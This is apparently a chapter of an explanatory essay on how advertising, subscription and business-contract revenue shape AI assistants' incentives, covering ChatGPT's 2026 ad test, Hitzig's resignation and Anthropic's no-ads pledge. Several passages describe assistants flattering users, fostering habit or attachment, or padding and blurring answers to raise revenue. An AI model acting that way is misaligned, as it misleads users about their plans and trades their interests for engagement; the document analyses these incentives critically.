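No single row would be conclusive. A user who endorses her companion might still want a limit at bedtime, and a lower bid might only mean that she had found another pastime. But if someone renewed in advance, did worse without the app and bid just as much for it after a month away, that would be strong evidence that she endorsed using it. The design needs about 400 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Participants in distress would have to be free to return to the app early, and the researchers should keep them in the analysis, because leaving them out would hide the people who benefit most from the companion or find it hardest to give up.

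The study would still have to account for the possibility that using a companion changes the preferences by which someone later judges it. In the British trial, a month with a relationship-seeking model increased people's wish for AI companionship. Researchers could ask new users, before their first conversation, what they hope to gain and what they would regret, such as dropping a weekly dinner with friends. Six months later, they could check whether those things had happened and ask the same questions again. If the nurse had once dreaded losing those dinners and now says she doesn't miss them, her answer could reflect either a considered change of mind or her attachment to the companion.

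## How advertising, subscriptions and business contracts reward the seller

Whether a developer profits from candour depends on who pays the developer and for what. The same assistant can lose money for a company that sells advertising and make money for one that sells subscriptions, even if users feel the same about it in both cases.

### What each kind of revenue rewards

Most of the money in consumer and business AI comes in one of three ways:

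advertising revenue per month = users × sessions per user × ads per session × price per ad

subscription revenue = payers × monthly fee × months kept

business revenue = seats × monthly fee per seat × months until the buyer stops renewing

None of these arrangements ties the seller's revenue directly to whether the bakery survives. Good advice affects that revenue only if it changes something the seller is paid for, for example by leading the baker to stay longer or ask more questions.

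Suppose a user has ten questions a month. A direct assistant answers each question in one session, and a rambling assistant takes two. Each session costs the seller 2 cents to run. A seller that shows ads earns 5 cents a session, while a seller of subscriptions charges $10 a month regardless of use. Each month 8% of users leave the direct assistant and 10% leave the rambling one, so users stay for an average of 12.5 and 10 months respectively (1 divided by the share who leave each month).

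| Assistant | Sessions a month | Average months kept | Profit per user from ads | Profit per user from subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 12.5 | $3.75 | $122.50 |
| Rambling | 20 | 10 | $6.00 | $96.00 |
| Rambling, but habit-forming | 20 | 20 | $12.00 | $192.00 |

In the first two rows, solving problems quickly cuts the advertising seller's profit by more than a third and raises the subscription seller's by more than a quarter. The advertising seller would recover the lost profit only if the direct assistant were so useful that the baker brought it 16 questions a month instead of 10, which could happen, since people return to things that work.

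The last row shows how habit can reverse the result for subscriptions. If the longer sessions become part of her evening and only 5% of such users leave each month, the subscription seller also does best with the assistant that wastes her time. A monthly fee rewards whatever keeps people paying, which can include attachment to a companion chatbot.

Candour is harder to sell than speed because some users dislike it at first. Suppose a candid assistant loses 12% of its subscribers in each of the first three months, then 5% a month because those who remain have found its advice sound. A flattering rival loses 8% every month. After three months, the candid assistant has kept 68 of every 100 subscribers and the flattering one 78. After eight months the candid one is ahead, and on average its subscribers pay for 16.3 months, against 12.5. A company that tested both for a quarter would release the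 flattering one, even though the candid one would be more profitable. This assumes that subscribers find out whether the advice was sound, which they often can't with a credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even after use.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* announced a test of ads in the United States for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. The ads would appear below answers, and more expensive plans would have none. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that users could turn off personalisation. It also promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

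OpenAI's test of ads in ChatGPT began on February 9. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people on the free plan can switch the ads off if they accept fewer free messages each day. The share who accept this small sacrifice would be useful evidence of how much people want to avoid ads, but OpenAI's post does not give it.

Revenue from ChatGPT ads grew quickly. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads Worldwide* reports that the American test passed an annualised rate of $100 million within six weeks. On August 31, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the rate at $1 billion. An annualised rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so OpenAI had not yet earned $1 billion from ads.

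OpenAI's annualized ad revenue of $1 billion is still small for a product with more than a billion weekly users, at about $1 per user per year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* put advertising at about 2.5% of the company's total revenue rate. One person on the Go plan pays $96 a year, as much as ads bring in from nearly a hundred average users. The $1 average understates what OpenAI earns per user in countries where ads are well established, but it suggests that in 2026 the company had much more to gain from converting a free user to a subscriber than from showing that user more ads.

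The incentive would be far stronger if OpenAI met its own targets. In April it told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). Even with two billion weekly users, that would be $50 per user per year. OpenAI's behavior while ads brought in $1 per user is weak evidence of how it would behave at $50.

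### How an ad reaches a conversation

OpenAI has told the trade press how its system selects ads for ChatGPT. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation separately from the model that writes the answer. The orchestrator turns the conversation into one or more search queries, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. If someone asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products, the query might be for shoes suitable for hiking. The system retrieves matching ads, filters and scores them, and enters the best in an auction that chooses the winner and sets the price. If no ad is suitable, the system shows none, which OpenAI regards as an ordinary success.

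According to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, ChatGPT's ad orchestrator has to confirm that an ad would be useful to the user before it factors in what the advertiser will pay. Users may see ads even if they haven't mentioned buying anything. For example, someone who asks how to format a résumé may see an ad for a graphic design platform.

A little outside evidence fits this account. For Buchodi's *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop*, a blogger recorded the data that ChatGPT sent to consenting users' phones. One account received six different ads in six conversations, each related to the subject of the chat, though the match could be loose. A conversation about visiting the Great Wall produced an ad for Chinese food delivery. Asianet Newsable reports that Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, estimated that about 26% of ChatGPT's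 responses carried an ad. Neither finding shows whether ads affect the answers.

Separating the two systems removes the most direct conflict, because the model that answers the baker has no information about which oven maker has paid. But the company can still earn more from some answers than from others. Suppose an oven maker pays $3 for each click. If ChatGPT praises the baker's plan, she has a 10% chance of clicking, so her visit is worth 30 cents. If it tells her that the shop loses money at the real rent, she has less need of an oven and a 2% chance of clicking, so the visit is worth 6 cents. This difference can matter even if no one adjusts an answer. When the company compares two new versions of the model, the more encouraging one will bring in more advertising income, and someone has to decide whether to count that income in the comparison. OpenAI's principles put trust ahead of revenue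 but do not cover that decision specifically.

A thorough answer can hurt ads in another way. In AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, Alex Yip of the analytics company AppsFlyer points out that a paid placement may not appeal to users if the assistant has already told them the best options and prices. He suggests that advertisers add a discount, which would at least benefit the user. A vaguer answer would also make the ad more attractive, at no cost to the advertiser.

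NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* points out that without access to the training process, users can't tell whether OpenAI has biased answers towards a product. Independence from advertisers is therefore a credence quality, like the fishing method behind a tin of tuna. An outside tester could put the same thousand shopping questions to accounts with ads and accounts without, then compare the recommendations. The test would reveal a bias that affected only accounts with ads, but it would miss one that OpenAI had trained into a model serving everybody.

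### Hitzig's objections

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day the test began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained why in a *New York Times* essay, *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, which DT Next reprinted.

Hitzig fears that advertising based on people's conversations with ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. People have told it about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, partly because they believed it had no other agenda. She does not think ads are wrong in themselves, and she expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles, but she thinks the revenue will give OpenAI strong reasons to override its own rules later. Facebook once promised its users control over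 their data and a vote on policy changes, and both promises eroded as the company came to depend on advertising that rewarded engagement.

She suspected that the erosion had already begun. She cited press reports that OpenAI optimises for the number of people who use ChatGPT each day, and thought it was probably doing so by making the model more flattering. A promise not to optimise for time spent doesn't rule out optimising for daily users. Under the advertising formula, someone who visits briefly every day can be worth more than someone who spends an hour there on Sunday.

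Her claim about flattery is the least certain part of the argument. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, extra flattery did not make people more eager to keep the same chatbot, so it may be a poor way to increase daily use. OpenAI released its most notorious flattering model, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, nine months before it announced any ads. A company that wants growth or renewals already has a reason to please its users, and advertising strengthens that reason.

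Events since February partly support her main prediction. In September, OpenAI introduced Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an ad chat with a bot that uses the brand's own information. Shortly before that, it began to let advertisers target particular people by email address or phone number, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. The January announcement had already suggested that users would be able to question ads, so the targeting is the clearer change, because OpenAI had spoken in February of guardrails against narrow targeting. Neither feature shows that ads influence ChatGPT's own answers or that OpenAI has given advertisers anyone's conversations. The programme has become more ambitious, as she expected, but there is no public sign that OpenAI has broken the promise that matters most to the baker.

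Hitzig wanted binding outside oversight instead of a company's own principles. She proposed a board with independent experts and user representatives that would have power over which conversations the company may use for advertising. The European Union has since imposed a different kind of oversight. On August 31 it designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, and gave OpenAI four months to comply with the additional duties. The duties listed in Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* include identifying and reducing risks to users' mental wellbeing. They may lead OpenAI to examine harms that don't show up in its revenue figures.

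### Rivals without ads

Five days before the test began, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* to keep ads out of conversations with its assistant. In the post's example, a user mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one with ads would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would push a company to get people to use the product longer and more often, although the most useful conversation may be short.

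The first two rows of the table above support that argument, and the third shows its limit. Anthropic writes that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". This is overstated, because a company that earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts also gains when users form a habit or enjoy being praised. The pledge rules out one source of bias but doesn't guarantee candour. Anthropic also left open the possibility of changing course, and said it would be open about its reasons if it did.

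The pledge cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI. Hitzig noted that Claude had a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy. Anthropic still earned more revenue in the June quarter, $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. An AI company can therefore grow very large without advertising, at least if it sells to businesses.

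Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was more cautious. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026), he said in January that there was nothing wrong with ads, which had paid for much of the consumer internet, but nobody had fully worked out how they fit an assistant meant to work for the individual. He contrasted assistants with search, where the user's intention is clear. He added that Google had "no plans" for ads in its Gemini assistant and would watch how people responded to OpenAI's. He did not pledge to keep ads out of Gemini, and Google's income from search advertising lets it wait.

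### Who pays, and what users did when ads arrived

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* reported more than 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. Consumer subscribers were about 5.6% of weekly users, or 6.6% with paying business users included. By December, OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). That is about 8.3% of weekly users.

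The December figure combines consumers and businesses. OpenAI did not give the split, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The fair comparison is therefore between 6.6% and 8.3%, not 5.6% and 8.3%.

These numbers rule out a mass departure over ads, but we can't tell from them how many people left because of ads, since new users could have replaced those who went. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* cites American media reports that OpenAI had expected to pass a billion users earlier in the year but met stronger competition.

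The rise in paying users also doesn't show that people upgraded to escape the ads. Subscribers get more messages and better features, and many of the new ones may be on the Go plan, which carries ads anyway. The share of users who pay is therefore a poor guide to how many people want to avoid advertising, and an even worse guide to how many want candid answers.

AdExchanger reported that only some eligible users saw ads in the first weeks of OpenAI's test. If OpenAI chose them at random, it could measure the effect of ads by comparing how many people in each group left, upgraded or asked fewer personal questions. In March the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads, but it published no figures and did not explain what the metrics were. The result also covers less than seven weeks, too short a time for people to notice a gradual change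 in the advice they get.

The best public evidence that some people dislike ads in an assistant comes from the response to Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements. In one, a man asks his therapist how to communicate better with his mother, and the therapist starts promoting a dating site. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and that its daily users rose 11% after the game.

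Daily use is a better measure than downloads, because many people download an app and never open it again. A gain of 11% is worth having, but an ad in a famous television slot would have brought in some new users whatever its message. To separate the two effects, Anthropic could have shown the joke about ads in some regions and a film about how well Claude writes code in others, then compared sign-ups. Even the people won over by the joke were choosing an assistant without ads, and had no particular reason to think it would be more critical of their business plans.

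### Paying to avoid advertising

Older products already let people pay instead of seeing ads. Kagi, a search engine, charges a subscription and shows no ads. In Europe, Meta has sold ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram since late 2023, under pressure from privacy and competition law.

The search company Kagi is paid by its users, so it has no advertiser to please and good reason to put the best result first. But it is a weak precedent for selling a candid assistant, because searchers can judge many results within a minute by clicking on them, which makes search largely an experience good. Someone who pays for good search results may be no better than anyone else at recognising good advice about a bakery.

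Meta's subscription has less to do with candour. It removes ads and the use of personal data to target them, but the subscriber still scrolls through a feed of posts and videos. Someone could pay every month for ad-free Instagram and lose as much sleep to it as before. The fee does not in itself make the content less "moreish", to use Kleinberg and colleagues' term.

Some reasons for avoiding ads have little to do with the quality of an answer. Ads take up space and attention, and many people dislike a company using their private conversations to sell them things. A user who pays to remove ads may still choose the warmest and most flattering style in the settings. The number of people who pay to avoid ads therefore reflects how many dislike advertising. To find out how many would pay for candour, a developer would need a separate test in which neither version has ads.

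### Employers as buyers

Companies that buy AI assistants for their staff seem more likely than individual consumers to pay for accuracy. They lose money when a contract contains a wrong clause or a program fails, and they often have people who can find out why. They also have more bargaining power than an individual customer. According to CTV News, OpenAI earns more revenue and higher margins per user from business customers, so it has good reason to listen to them.

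Hassabis told Axios that business customers were pushing AI companies towards stronger guarantees on safety, security and the handling of sensitive data, and that commercial pressure was on the whole encouraging the right behaviour. He has an interest in that view, since he runs a laboratory whose parent company sells to these customers. But it is plausible, because a buyer can write such guarantees into a contract and check that they are met. It is much harder to write a clause requiring an assistant to tell an analyst that her forecast is too optimistic.

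What a company rewards also depends on what its managers can see. Suppose one assistant helps a team produce 40 reports a week, with serious errors in 10% of them, while a more careful one helps it produce 30, with serious errors in 2%. Each sound report is worth $100, and each serious error eventually costs $500.

| | Fast assistant | Careful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 40 | 30 |
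| Value of sound reports | $3,600 | $2,940 |
| Later cost of errors | $2,000 | $300 |
| True weekly value | $1,600 | $2,640 |

The careful assistant is worth $1,040 more a week than the fast one. But a manager will renew the fast one if they judge by the number of reports, or if they value the reports correctly but never connect the errors with the tool. In this example, the company will choose the careful assistant only if it traces at least 39% of the cost of errors to the assistant that made them. A software team that logs every fault might well manage that, but a marketing department that commissions strategy papers probably can't, because a poor strategy has many possible causes and may take years to fail.

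The seller's incentives also depend on the form of the contract. When a company pays per seat, the fee is the same whether an employee uses the assistant all day or never opens it, so the seller gains from idle seats until the buyer notices them. When a company pays for usage, the seller earns more if the assistant writes at length or needs three attempts at a task. Advertising also rewards volume, but a company that pays for usage can see its bill grow, which gives it a reason to look for a more concise assistant.

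An employer that buys an AI assistant for its staff doesn't have to sit through the assistant's criticism, so the seller has less reason to soften it. Employees can still stop using a tool they find tiresome, and a manager who sees few logins may cancel it. A company could reduce this risk by judging the assistant on a sample of finished work, checked by someone who doesn't know which tool was used.

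An employer's interests also differ from its employees'. A junior accountant may want to learn how to find mistakes herself, while her firm wants the accounts finished by Friday and expects her to leave in two years. The firm would pay for correct figures but not for her education. Business demand is most likely to favour accuracy in work that someone checks, and may do much less for users' learning or wellbeing.

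### People who cannot pay

More than nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing, and many of them could not afford to. OpenAI mainly defends advertising by saying it keeps the product available to them. Benji Shomair, who is in charge of making money from ChatGPT, said that OpenAI's mission of benefiting all humanity "actually requires [us] to build an ad business", AdExchanger reports. His colleague Samantha Jacobson made the same case to marketers in October. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* was sceptical, noting that earlier platforms had also made promises about trust and that free users of ChatGPT give up something more personal than a few minutes of a film.

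The argument still has force. For some people, $8 a month is the price of several meals. If they would otherwise have no assistant, or one that stops after a few messages, an accurate answer with a hot sauce ad underneath is a good deal. A market in which only subscribers could get candid advice would also exclude many of the people who need it most, such as a baker who can't spare $8 a month and is therefore less able to survive a bad lease.

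Free users have less influence over the product than paying users because they have no payment to cancel, and they bring in advertising revenue only as long as they keep coming back. If ads ever affected answers, free users would get the worse advice unless they switched the ads off and accepted the message limit that comes with doing so.

Hitzig rejects the choice between excluding poorer users and exposing them to manipulation. Her preferred alternatives include a surcharge on companies that use AI to do work they once paid people to do. The surcharge would fund free access, much as American telephone companies contribute to rural service. This looks affordable at the scale of August 2026, when ads brought in $1 billion of OpenAI's annual revenue of about $40 billion. OpenAI could have replaced that money by collecting 2.6% more from its other customers. It would lose some of them to rivals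 that added no surcharge, unless a law required those rivals to add it too. If advertising grew to $100 billion a year while OpenAI's other revenue merely doubled, replacing the ad revenue would require the other customers to pay more than twice as much.
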